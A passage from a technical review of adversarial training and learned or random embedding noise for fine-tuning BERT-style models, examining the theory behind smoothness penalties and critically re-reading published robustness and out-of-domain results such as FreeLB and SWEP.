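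A two-class classifier's prediction is a single number, the probability of "positive". For small perturbations, only one line through the embedding space affects this number, so both kinds of attack move along that line. The label-based attack always lowers the probability of the right answer, while the virtual attack may raise or lower it. The attacks differ more when there are many possible answers.

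Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two objectives in the simplest possible model, a line y = θx. With a fixed perturbation *δ*, the penalty for a changed prediction is (θδ)², and the best slope becomes

θ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ (xᵢ² + δ²)

A larger perturbation moves the slope towards zero, so a model trained with too strong a penalty learns to ignore its input. Something similar may have happened when Miyato and colleagues trained on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, with 9,596 labelled reviews and almost 8 million unlabelled ones. Virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while label-based adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. They suspected that the consistency loss on the unlabelled reviews had outweighed the loss on the labelled ones.

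SMART, by Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), adapts the label-free attack to fine-tuning models such as BERT. It measures the change in the prediction with symmetric KL, or with the squared difference when the answer is a single number, and keeps every coordinate of the perturbation within plus or minus 0.00001. It takes one step of up to 0.001 per coordinate, then clips any coordinate that exceeds the limit. Because the step can be a hundred times the limit, most coordinates end at plus or minus 0.00001, and the search mainly determines their signs.

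For the six-token review, SMART's whole perturbation has a length of about 0.0007, less than 1/200 of the smallest limit that Abouzaid and colleagues used for FreeLB. The model is almost certainly close enough to linear over that distance for one step to suffice. However, the perturbation is as small as R3F's noise, so the same doubts about rounding and dropout apply.

SMART also penalizes the model at each update for making predictions that differ from those of a running average of its earlier versions, which limits how quickly fine-tuning changes the model. A comparison between SMART and ordinary fine-tuning therefore measures the combined effect of this penalty and the adversarial training.

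### Perturbations for each token, and a larger radius

Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, object that FreeLB starts from fresh noise each time, although the same words recur across texts. Their method stores the latest perturbation of every token in the vocabulary and starts from it the next time that token appears. The stored perturbations take up as much space as the embedding table, about 23 million numbers for BERT. A stored perturbation may not suit the next text, though. A shift of "bad" that raises the loss on a positive review would tend to lower it on a negative one, so the gradient steps may first have to undo the stored shift.

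Li and Qiu also replace the single limit for the text with a scaling for each token. They multiply each token's perturbation by its length divided by that of the longest perturbation in the text, so important words move far and unimportant ones hardly at all. This strengthens a difference that FreeLB already has, because its step follows the gradient of the whole text, which is larger for tokens that matter more to the loss. Li and Qiu therefore overstate the contrast when they present FreeLB's limit as insensitive to differences between tokens.

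Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, removed the projection from FreeLB to make FreeLB++. After *t* steps of length *α*, the perturbation can be at most t · α from its start, so the number of steps sets the radius. They used 30 steps for news articles and 10 for film reviews. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *DSRM*, report that this method multiplies training time by nearly 15.

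Accuracy on clean news articles peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under word-substitution attacks peaked at 30. Both fell beyond their peaks, which Li and colleagues attribute to perturbed examples that no longer resemble the originals. More steps also mean more training copies and a more thorough search, so these results don't isolate the effect of the radius, *ε*. In a separate test that changed only *ε*, FreeLB's accuracy under one attack rose from 30.5% at ε = 0.01 to 45.8% at ε = 1.

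How much FreeLB++ improves on FreeLB depends on the perturbation limit FreeLB normally uses. Li and colleagues cite 0.01 as the usual limit, whereas Abouzaid and colleagues attribute their range of 0.15 to 0.6 to the original paper. If the higher range is right, part of FreeLB++'s advantage comes from being compared with an unusually weak FreeLB.

### Searching over real words

Word-level adversarial training applies the same min-max idea to text by replacing words until the loss is high, then training the model on the altered sentence. Words can't be changed in small steps, which makes the search hard. A text of *m* words with *n* substitutes for each has (n + 1)ᵐ versions, including the original. With ten substitutes per word, "The film was not bad" has about 161,000 versions, and a news article of 44 words has more than 10⁴⁵. Even a heuristic search can take tens of thousands of forward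 passes for one example, compared with three forward and backward passes for FreeLB.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes a faster search called A2T. It ranks all words by the gradient at their embeddings, which takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas ranking them by deletion takes one forward pass per word. This halved the running time of a standard attack, and using a smaller model to check that the meaning is preserved reduced it further. The checking model still takes up memory needed for training, so A2T generates its examples before each pass through the data, and only for part of the training set. By the end of the pass, the model is training on examples generated against an older version of itself.

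Gao and colleagues tried to avoid both kinds of search with DSRM, which gives more weight to training examples when doing so would raise the loss on held-out text. Their theory covers any shift of the data up to a certain distance, including shifted embeddings, but the algorithm can only reweight texts already in the batch.

### Points that belong to no word

Zhu and colleagues call an attacker who can move embeddings strictly stronger than one who can only change words, because the first can reach points that no text produces. That is true only if the size limit is large enough to include real word substitutions. In the RAPT example, "country" and "countries" have a cosine similarity of 0.4, so if both vectors have length 1 they are about 1.1 apart, beyond FreeLB's limit of 0.15 to 0.6 for a whole text. The attacks that Li and colleagues ran on news articles could change 30% of the words,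 or about 13 in an average article, which would be a distance of roughly 4.

Embedding attacks of the usual size therefore don't cover the inputs that word attacks produce. Adversarial training on embeddings still raised BERT's accuracy under word attacks, in one case from 19.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 31.6% with FreeLB. Since the model never trained near the substituted texts, the gain probably comes from the model responding more smoothly to input changes in general.

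Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, tried to make perturbations correspond to words. Their method requires each token's perturbation to be a weighted sum of the directions from its embedding to those of its ten nearest neighbours. The gradient sets the weights, so the largest weight shows which replacement would raise the loss the most. A person can read the perturbation as a proposed substitution, although the model still trains on a point between word embeddings.

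Moving a word's embedding towards a neighbour can make the label wrong. If "bad" is a near neighbour of "good", as in the network that Miyato and colleagues trained with dropout alone, the ten directions for "good" would include one towards "bad". A long enough step in that direction would reverse a review's meaning without changing its label.

Altinisik and colleagues describe another method, in which a language model trained to fill in masked words translates the perturbed vectors back into text. This produces real sentences, though not necessarily good ones. Gao and colleagues cite studies in which texts from substitution attacks often contained grammatical errors and did not keep the original meaning.

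## Why should small changes to embeddings prepare a model for text from another domain?

The usual explanation is that perturbation makes a model smooth around its training texts, so that small changes to their embeddings change its output only a little. If a question about a biomedical paper lies close to Wikipedia questions that the model answers correctly, the model should answer it correctly too. The mathematics of this smoothing is sound for small noise, but the claim that text from another domain lies close enough to benefit is much weaker.

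### What random noise adds to the loss

Adding noise *δ* to the embeddings *x* of a text changes the loss. Keeping one more term than the first-order expansion gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how the gradient *g* changes as *x* moves. Suppose each coordinate of *δ* is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance σ². Over many draws, g · δ averages zero because steps up the slope cancel steps down it. In the last term, products of two different coordinates also average zero, so only the diagonal of *H* remains:

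average of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

The trace tr(H), the sum of the diagonal entries of H, measures the total curvature of the loss. For example, moving *x* by 0.1 in either direction from the minimum raises the loss by 0.05 if the loss there is 5x², but by only 0.005 if it is 0.5x². Training with noise therefore favours models whose loss is flat around the training texts.

The slope term cancels only if the noise averages to zero. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) shows that part of the term remains when the noise turns random pixels of an image black or white. Part of it also remains with word dropout if the kept vectors are not rescaled, because the dropout then pulls every embedding towards zero on average.

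Curvature can be negative, so a penalty on it has no lower limit. Bishop solved this problem for the squared error between an output *y* and a target *t*, where the added term splits in two:

(σ²/2) · Σᵢ [ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) · ∂²y/∂xᵢ² ]

Bishop's formula has an extra ½ in front of the (y − t) term, apparently by mistake, but that term drops out anyway. At the minimum of the error, the output differs from the average target for that input only by an amount proportional to σ², so the average of y − t is almost zero and only the squared slopes remain. The Jacobian, *J*, is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input coordinate, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries.

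Bishop assumed unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach that minimum. Fine-tuning on a few thousand reviews does not meet the first condition. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) argues that the term Bishop dropped matters while a deep network is still training. In its experiments, which added noise to the weights instead of the inputs, the noise's effect on this term was harmful. The paper also points out that the slope term can strongly affect training even though it averages zero.

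Yadav's SymNoise trains on x + δ and x − δ together, so the slope terms cancel exactly at every step and the average of the two losses is L(x) + ½ δᵀHδ. The condition Yadav uses to motivate the method, f(x + δ) = f(x − δ), restricts the slope, although Yadav describes it as a strict limit on curvature. For example, ax² satisfies the condition at zero for any a, however sharply it curves. The curvature penalty comes instead from the loss on the two copies.

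### How confidence changes the penalty

Classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, Bishop's argument leads to the penalty

(σ²/2) · Σᵢ (∂p/∂xᵢ)² / (p(1 − p))

The expression that Cheng and colleagues derived for the consistency loss under small noise has a similar form:

D ≈ (k/2) · δᵀ Jᵀ diag(1/f) J δ

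J δ gives the change in each answer's probability, and diag(1/f) divides the square of each change by that answer's probability. The constant *k* depends only on the divergence and is 1 for KL. The second derivatives disappear because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the model does not need to be near its minimum.

With two answers, the changes in probability are equal and opposite, and 1/p + 1/(1 − p) equals 1/(p(1 − p)), so the KL consistency loss averaged over the noise equals Bishop's penalty. Once a model fits the data well, training on the labels of noisy copies therefore smooths it in the same way as training for consistent predictions. The consistency loss smooths the model this way from the start of training, and its weight can be changed without changing the noise.

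Dividing by p(1 − p) looks as if it would penalize confident answers most, but the slope of *p* also depends on *p*. A classifier usually computes a score *s* and converts it into a probability with the logistic function, which makes ∂p/∂x equal to p(1 − p) · ∂s/∂x. In terms of the score, the penalty is

(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · Σᵢ (∂s/∂xᵢ)²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5, and 0.0099 when it gives a probability of 0.99. For the same slope of the score, the penalty is about 25 times as large in the first case. Noise therefore mainly flattens the score near the decision boundary, where a small shift could change the answer.

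The penalty can also be too small to matter. Cheng and colleagues' random noise has a length of 0.001 per token, so the variance of each coordinate is 0.001²/768, or about 1.3 billionths. If the consistency loss has a weight of 10, the highest they tried, and the model is undecided, the penalty adds as much as 0.01 to the loss only if a step of length 0.001 in the steepest direction changes the probability by about 0.6. No usable classifier is that sensitive, so the noise alone can hardly explain the gains they measured. They followed BERT's default settings, which include dropout, so dropout may account for much of the effect, as it may in R3F.

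Adversarial perturbations are less affected by this problem because their effect on the loss shrinks in proportion to their length, while the random penalty shrinks with the square of the length. Cheng and colleagues also show that the square of the Jacobian's effect in its steepest direction is at most 2/c² times the worst KL divergence within a small radius *c*. Random noise penalizes the sum over all directions.

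A few tokens have most of the influence on a language model's output. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how strongly the outputs of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma respond to each token's embedding in texts of 256 tokens. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. Noise spread evenly over a text therefore mostly falls on tokens that hardly affect the output.

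### From nearby texts to nearby distributions

Yi and colleagues turned the smoothness argument into a theorem about out-of-distribution error. They measure the shift with the Wasserstein distance, which pairs each text *u* from one distribution with a text *v* from the other and uses the pairing that keeps the distances smallest:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over pairings of the average of ‖u − v‖_p^p )^(1/p)

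Suppose one distribution has two equally likely points on a line, at 0 and 1, and the other has points at 0 and 2. The best pairing leaves gaps of 0 and 1, so W₂ is √½, or about 0.71. W_∞ is the largest gap in the best pairing, which is 1 here.

The ball of radius *r* around the training distribution contains every distribution within distance *r* of it. Yi and colleagues define the OOD error as the gap between two losses: the highest average loss on any distribution in the ball, and the average loss on the training examples. A model is input-robust with radius *r* and tolerance ε if

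average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of |L(x + δ) − L(x)| ] ≤ ε

A lemma connects the two definitions by showing that the highest loss over a W_∞ ball equals the average loss under the worst perturbation of each text. The ball only requires that no coordinate of any text move by more than *r*, so the worst distribution moves each text to its own worst point. Adversarial training tries to minimize this average on the training examples.

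The theorem states that if a model is input-robust with radius 2r and tolerance ε on *n* training examples, then with probability at least 1 − θ,

OOD error ≤ ε + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ) ] / n )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | Average change in the loss under the worst perturbation of each training example |
| M | Largest possible loss |
| d | Number of coordinates in an input |
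| D | Largest distance between two possible inputs, adding the differences in all coordinates |
| r | Radius of the ball, in the largest change to any coordinate |
| n | Number of training examples |
| θ | Probability that the bound fails |

The proof divides the space of inputs into cells no wider than *r*. A new text from the training distribution is within *r* of any training example in its cell, and the shift can move it by another *r*, so the model must be robust over 2*r*. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating how often texts fall into each cell from *n* examples. The bound does not contain the number of weights, so it does not get worse for larger networks.

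For text, however, the square root is too large for the bound to be useful. The review "The film was not bad." has *d* = 4,608 coordinates, and if embeddings have a length of about 1, *D* is around 200. With *r* = 0.1, the exponent is 40,001, and 2*d* raised to that power has more than 150,000 digits. Dividing by the 67,000 examples in SST-2 removes only about five of them. With that many examples, *r* would have to be about 40 to bring the square root below 1. The coordinates of two word embeddings differ by much less than 1, so a model that robust would give almost the same output for every text.

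Under W₂, which limits only the average movement, the model must be robust over a radius of 2r/ε. If ε is 0.1, this radius is twenty times the size of the shift. Yi and colleagues note that ε cannot go to zero, because the model would then have to be robust over all inputs and its output would be almost constant.

They also prove that adversarial training reaches a small ε, but the proof assumes that the loss curves downward in every direction around each training example. This assumption fails even for a logistic classifier, a simple model for yes-or-no answers, because its loss never curves downward. The theorem gives a reason to expect a smoother model to do better on nearby distributions, but its numerical bounds guarantee nothing for real text.

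Newer theory still uses the same kind of ball. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which studies how transformers learn tasks from examples in their prompt, allows the test distribution to be anywhere within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the expected one. Its guarantees also depend on the real shift staying within that distance.

### Does another domain lie inside the ball?

Yi and colleagues state that their bound gives no useful guarantee when *r* is large, and they name ImageNet-R as a case it does not cover. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects that image models usually learn from photographs, so most pixels change. Most words also change between Wikipedia and biomedical papers, which Cheng and colleagues describe as very different in topic and style.

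Even replacing one word goes beyond the usual perturbation sizes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour, using the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median 0.106. Yi and colleagues used a limit of 0.001 per coordinate when they compared the smoothness of pre-trained models. If distances in BERT-base are similar, a perturbation within that limit cannot turn one word into another. The only distribution of real texts in a W_∞ ball of that radius is then the training distribution.

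A W₂ ball is less restrictive because a few texts can move far if the rest stay still. With a radius of 0.6, the largest limit that Abouzaid and colleagues used for FreeLB, at most 30% of texts could differ from a training text by one swap such as "country" for "countries", a distance of about 1.1. A paragraph in which 100 words have each moved by 1.1 is at a distance of 11. At most 0.3% of texts could be that far away, but a test set of biomedical passages consists entirely of such paragraphs.

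The first words that a growing ball around an embedding reaches are also the least relevant to a change of topic. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that the smallest token replacements in a BERT model trained on IMDb reviews mostly involved commas, full stops and numbers.

These distances are measured at the embedding layer. Later layers might place a biomedical question near a Wikipedia question with the same structure, such as "Which protein binds to ...?" and "Which river flows into ...?", but smoothness at the embedding layer does not guarantee this.

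Noise can still help on inputs outside the perturbation ball. Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned an image transformer with Gaussian noise in one out of every few passes through the data, and its error rate on ImageNet-R fell from 55.9% to 53.8%. They believe this is mainly because noise lets training escape narrow minima of the loss and settle in wider ones. If so, noise works as a general regulariser and can help even when the new domain is not close to the training data.

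### Training BERT on one source and testing on another

Yi and colleagues tested their claim on language by fine-tuning BERT-base with ordinary and adversarial training. For adversarial training, they perturbed the word embeddings as FreeLB does, limiting either the perturbation's length or its largest coordinate. They trained each model on data from one source and tested it on data from another. The tasks were sentiment, inference, and sentence similarity, the last using the STS-B benchmark. STS-B scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

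| Training source | Test source | Ordinary | Adversarial, length limit | Adversarial, coordinate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| MNLI telephone | MNLI letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| MNLI telephone | MNLI face-to-face | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |
| STS-B headlines | STS-B news (MSRpar) | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 |
| STS-B news (MSRpar) | STS-B headlines | 75.58 | 75.27 | 76.12 |
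| STS-B image captions (Images) | STS-B video captions (MSRvid) | 89.52 | 90.61 | 90.09 |
| STS-B video captions (MSRvid) | STS-B image captions (Images) | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 |

The coordinate limit improved seven of the eight results, and the length limit improved six. The gain on IMDb is the most reliable because it is 1.4 points, or about 360 of the 25,000 test reviews. In the other direction, from IMDb to SST-2, the gain is only about 13 reviews if the test used SST-2's usual development set of 872. The improvement from headlines to news sentences is the largest, but it depends heavily on the type of limit. Yi and colleagues do not report the variation between random seeds for any of these scores.

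None of the tests involves a change as large as the one from Wikipedia to biomedicine. SST-2 and IMDb both contain film reviews. Ordinary BERT scored only half a point lower on letters than on telephone conversations, and the adversarially trained models scored higher on letters. The gain from adversarial training on this shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Yi and colleagues put more weight on the gap between the in-domain score and the score on the other source. Adversarial training narrowed that gap in nearly every case, but a gap can also narrow because the in-domain score falls. After training on video captions with the coordinate limit, BERT scored 96.65 instead of 98.55 on video captions and 83.11 instead of 84.12 on image captions. The gap shrank from 14.43 to 13.54 although both scores fell. The in-domain correlations of about 98 are also suspiciously high, since BERT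 usually reaches about 90 or less on unseen pairs from this benchmark. If Yi and colleagues measured them on training pairs, the gaps for the similarity task mean little.

On sentiment and inference, in-domain accuracy changed by about half a point or less, while accuracy on data from the other source rose by about 1 to 2 points. That fits the smoothness argument. However, Yi and colleagues did not include random noise in these tests, so it is unclear whether the gain requires an adversarial search.

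Their image experiments show more clearly where the gains are likely to occur. They trained a network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and tested it on corrupted versions. Adversarial training with the coordinate limit raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 34.75% to 80.18%, and average accuracy over fifteen corruptions from 57.75% to 73.78%. But it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 67.03% to 41.00%, and on images with altered contrast from 36.83% to 16.10%. It helped most with corruptions that resemble small perturbations and reduced accuracy when the whole image changed. As the perturbation size grew, accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell, because larger perturbations reduced accuracy on clean images.

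### Pre-training may already supply the smoothness

If smoothness helps on unfamiliar text, a model may gain much of it during pretraining. BERT trains by predicting masked words, so it already has to cope with damaged inputs. Yi and colleagues compared BERT, RoBERTa and a network of the same shape with random weights. They searched in three steps for the worst perturbation of the embeddings, changing each coordinate by at most 0.001, and measured how far the last layer's outputs moved. They used the training sentences of two small tasks, one on paraphrases and one on grammar. BERT's outputs moved less than the random network's, and RoBERTa's moved less than BERT's.

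RoBERTa was trained for longer and on more text than BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues had found that it generalizes better to new sources. Yi and colleagues suggest that smoothness explains this difference. The evidence is only a ranking of three models, and RoBERTa's additional training could have improved smoothness and generalization independently. The comparison with the random network is also uneven because the same perturbation is larger relative to its embeddings, which have a typical length of 0.55, compared with about 1 for BERT.

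Yi and colleagues also have a theorem for this case. It bounds a pre-trained model's OOD loss on a new task by its OOD loss in pre-training plus 2M times the total variation distance between the pre-training and fine-tuning inputs, where M is the largest possible loss. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no inputs, so at 0.5 the added term already equals M. Fine-tuning data that pair two sentences in a special format probably overlap little with ordinary web text, so this bound is unlikely to be informative either.

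Large language models seem to have a similar smoothness. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that they assign meaning to points between word embeddings, even when those points do not correspond to any clear concept. Such models may therefore need embedding noise less than BERT did, although the finding does not show that their outputs at those points are correct.

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to noise and override any smoothness gained in pre-training, so the choice of fine-tuning loss may matter as much as added noise. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, deleted growing shares of the words in a text and measured how fast eight pre-trained encoders lost accuracy on a similarity task. The rates of decline ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After 5,000 steps of the same contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related sentences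 similar vectors, all eight rates were between 1.41 and 1.57.

The same study suggests that robustness to one kind of noise does not readily transfer to another. Deleting words had nearly the same effect across 18 large language models, but the effect of wrong letters varied more. A single wrong letter can make the tokenizer split a word into several unrelated pieces, and at the same rate of corruption, wrong letters disturb the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleted words. Training with noise improved accuracy under noise by up to 19%, but that gain was measured at the scale of noise used in training.

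### When a model should not be smooth

Haris and colleagues measure noise stability, the average product of a model's outputs on an input and on a noisy copy of it:

Stab(f) = average of f(X) · f(Y), where Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

*Z* is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ sets how much of the original remains. A stable function depends mostly on simple combinations of a few inputs. The analysis shows that attention layers can pass stability on in proportion to ρ. With random weights, noise can also change which token a position attends to, which reduces stability further.

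They also trained small transformers with a penalty for instability, which they computed by replacing random tokens. On next-word prediction for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, the ordinary model became less stable as it trained. The model with the penalty stayed stable and reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. The validation text came from the same source as the training text, so this experiment measured speed of learning and did not test the model on new domains.

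Their parity task shows why more stability is not always better. The model had to determine whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions was odd, and its stability fell as it learned the task. Changing one of those positions reverses the right answer, so a model that gives the same answer before and after the change must be wrong once. Similarly, removing "not" from "The film was not bad" reverses its meaning. A model that ignored small changes everywhere, even at "not", would be smoother but less accurate.

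Adversarial training may also favour the wrong features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) argues that an attacker with a fixed budget does less damage when the evidence for an answer is spread over many features. In a linear model, if the same total evidence is spread evenly over ten tokens instead of resting on one, a perturbation of fixed length lowers the score by only about 32% (1/√10) as much. Adversarial training with a length limit therefore rewards a model for using spurious features, which are correlated with the right answer in the training data but do not cause it. Such a model does worse on new data where that correlation no longer holds. Experiments on twenty image models supported this.

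Word overlap in natural language inference is this kind of evidence, spread over many tokens, while "not" is a single token. If the argument is right, adversarial training should make BERT worse on HANS, where the overlap shortcut fails. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it made BERT better. However, their perturbations were very small and targeted the model's predictions instead of the labels, so adversarial training could still hurt performance on HANS with the larger perturbations that FreeLB allows.

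## Can a model learn how much noise each word can bear?

Random noise perturbs every word in the same way, although some words matter more than others. Suppose a passage contains "the Seine flows through Paris" and the question is "Which river flows through Paris?" A model can still answer if noise blurs "the", but it may fail if noise blurs "Seine". Lee and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network, a noise generator, to set the noise for each word from its context. They called the method SWEP (stochastic word embedding perturbation) and tested it on out-of-distribution questions from five sources not used in training.

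### From a word's context to its noise

The generator sits on top of the question-answering model and works from that model's final vector for each token, which already reflects the surrounding words. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program runs BERT on the unchanged question and passage. This gives the ordinary loss on the correct answer and a context vector *h* for each token.
2. The generator, a network of two layers, turns *h* into a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² for every coordinate of the token's word embedding.
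3. For each coordinate, the program draws a random number *ε* from the standard normal distribution and computes the multiplier z = μ + σ · ε.
4. The program multiplies the word embedding *e* by *z*, coordinate by coordinate.
5. It runs BERT again on the perturbed embeddings and computes the loss on the same answer.
6. It updates the weights of BERT and of the generator together.

Because step 3 keeps all the randomness in *ε*, the loss is a differentiable function of *μ* and *σ*, and the backward pass can compute how the generator should change them. The gradient that passes through the generator stops at *h*, before reaching BERT, because an untrained generator would otherwise disturb BERT's weights early in training. BERT still learns from the perturbed text through the loss in step 5.

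The generator is small because it reuses BERT's context vectors. It adds about 1.8 million weights to BERT-base's 110 million, and fine-tuning took less than four hours on a single Titan XP graphics card.

The table shows one step for the token "river". The numbers are invented, and the embedding has three coordinates instead of 768.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
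| Embedding *e* | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean *μ* | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation *σ* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Random draw *ε* | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Multiplier z = μ + σ · ε | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Perturbed embedding e · z | 0.60 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| KL penalty | 0.208 | 0.003 | 0.751 |

The noise moves the embedding by 0.117, about a fifth of the embedding's length. The next time this question appears in training, the model draws new noise, so the perturbed vector is different.

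### What keeps the noise from vanishing

The part of the training objective that deals with the noise has two terms, and training maximizes their difference:

average over z of log p(answer | text, z) − β · Σ KL(q(zₜ), prior)

The first term is the log-likelihood of the correct answer given the perturbed text. Noise usually makes the answer harder to find, so a generator trained on this term alone could simply shrink *σ* towards zero. The second term prevents this. It measures the KL divergence between the generator's distribution *q* for each token *t* and a fixed prior distribution, which has mean 1 and variance 0.1 in every coordinate. The weight β sets how much this term counts. For one coordinate, the divergence is

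KL = ½ · [ (σ² + (μ − 1)²) / 0.1 − 1 − ln(σ² / 0.1) ]

The penalty is zero when *μ* is 1 and *σ*² is 0.1, and it grows without limit as *σ* approaches zero. In the table, the third coordinate has the least noise and the largest penalty. The generator therefore benefits from reducing the noise only where doing so makes the answer much more likely.

This reverses the aim of adversarial training, because SWEP's generator learns noise under which BERT can still answer correctly. But the likelihood term preserves only the answer, not the meaning of the text. If a passage mentions only one river, BERT may still answer correctly after the noise moves the embedding of "river" towards that of "lake".

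The generator also learns only from the training questions, so it has no information about what kind of noise would help on Reddit or in biomedicine. *Meta Dropout* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same research group at KAIST, a South Korean university, instead trained a multiplicative noise generator for image classification to reduce errors on examples that the classifier had not trained on.

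*Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) applies the same pair of terms further up the network. It limits how much information a sentence's representation can carry, so that the classifier has to drop irrelevant features. This improved accuracy on 13 of 15 out-of-domain inference benchmarks. SWEP's KL term can have a similar effect, since a noisy embedding also carries less information.

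The full SWEP objective gives the ordinary log-likelihood on the clean text and the noise objective a weight of 0.5 each.

Lee and colleagues also show that SWEP is a form of dropout that depends on the input. If z̃ is a multiplier drawn from the prior, which is Gaussian dropout with about 9% of values dropped, then the generator's multiplier is

z = (σ / √0.1) · z̃ + (μ − σ / √0.1)

For the second coordinate in the table, z̃ is 1 − 0.316 = 0.684. The formula multiplies it by 0.949 and adds 0.051, which gives 0.7 again. The generator thus rescales and shifts an ordinary dropout mask for each word.

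### Training on Wikipedia questions and testing elsewhere

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base only on the 86,588 training questions of SQuAD. They tested it on 10,507 held-out SQuAD questions and on five other sets: 7,938 new questions about Wikipedia articles, 10,065 about New York Times articles, 9,803 about Reddit posts, 9,885 about Amazon reviews and 1,504 biomedical questions from BioASQ.

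The fixed-noise variant shows what the generator contributes. Like SWEP, it trains on a clean and a noisy copy of each example, but it draws the multipliers directly from the prior. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test set | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian dropout | Fixed noise | SWEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 88.62 | 88.71 | 88.78 | 89.04 | 89.43 |
| New Wikipedia | 87.02 | 88.38 | 87.23 | 87.83 | 88.28 |
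| New York Times | 86.54 | 86.53 | 86.35 | 86.81 | 86.92 |
| BioASQ | 59.77 | 60.30 | 61.37 | 60.80 | 61.72 |
| Reddit | 76.97 | 77.61 | 77.73 | 78.16 | 78.45 |
| Amazon | 75.38 | 75.83 | 75.98 | 76.22 | 76.84 |

SWEP scored highest everywhere except on the new Wikipedia questions, where adversarial training was 0.1 points ahead. On the five other sources, SWEP beat ordinary training by an average of 1.3 points. Fixed noise gained 0.8 points, so nearly two thirds of the improvement did not need the generator. In-domain F1 also rose by 0.8, so part of the gain may come from higher accuracy in general.

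The tests also differ in difficulty. Ordinary BERT lost only about two points on the new Wikipedia questions and on the New York Times, so results on these sets are weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar text. It lost about 12 points on Reddit, 13 on Amazon and 29 on BioASQ, and SWEP recovered less than two of those 29 points.

BioASQ is also the smallest set. SWEP answered 711 of its questions exactly right, compared with 698 for fixed noise and 682 for ordinary training. Results from the two dropout-like baselines suggest how unstable such scores are. Gaussian dropout and fixed noise use almost the same noise, with variances of 0.11 and 0.10, and differ mainly in whether the model also trains on the clean copy. On BioASQ, Gaussian dropout scored 0.6 points higher than fixed noise in F1 but 1.1 points lower in exact match.

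### One run per score

Lee and colleagues report a single score for each method and test set. They report no repeated runs, random seeds or margins of error, so readers have to judge from other work how much such scores vary.

F1 scores on SQuAD itself vary little. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports BERT-base scores of about 88, with spreads between 0.02 and 0.12, so the 0.8-point in-domain gain is probably real.

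Out-of-domain scores vary more. *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?* (Sultan, Sil and Florian, 2022) reports results for six BERT-base models, each trained on a different five of six question-answering datasets. Their F1 on BioASQ had a standard deviation of 1.4. Because the training data also changed, this overstates the effect of the random seed, but it is larger than the 0.9 points by which SWEP beat fixed noise on BioASQ.

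The gains appear on all six test sets, but this doesn't fully make up for the missing repeats. Each method's six scores presumably come from the same fine-tuned model, so a lucky run would raise several of them at once.

### Two smaller models, two different results

SWEP helped ELECTRA-small more than it helped BERT. It raised ELECTRA-small's average F1 on the five other sources by 1.4 points over ordinary training, and fixed noise accounted for only 0.6 of that gain. On BioASQ, fixed noise did slightly worse than ordinary training (54.19 against 54.32), while SWEP reached 55.72.

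T5-small gave a mixed result. This model writes its answer word by word, whereas BERT and ELECTRA mark where the answer begins and ends in the passage.

| Test set | Ordinary | Adversarial | Fixed noise | SWEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 85.66 | 84.19 | 85.47 | 85.67 |
| New Wikipedia | 84.17 | 82.94 | 84.18 | 84.35 |
| New York Times | 83.88 | 82.84 | 84.04 | 84.81 |
| BioASQ | 54.18 | 52.79 | 54.47 | 55.80 |
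| Reddit | 74.25 | 72.57 | 74.04 | 73.93 |
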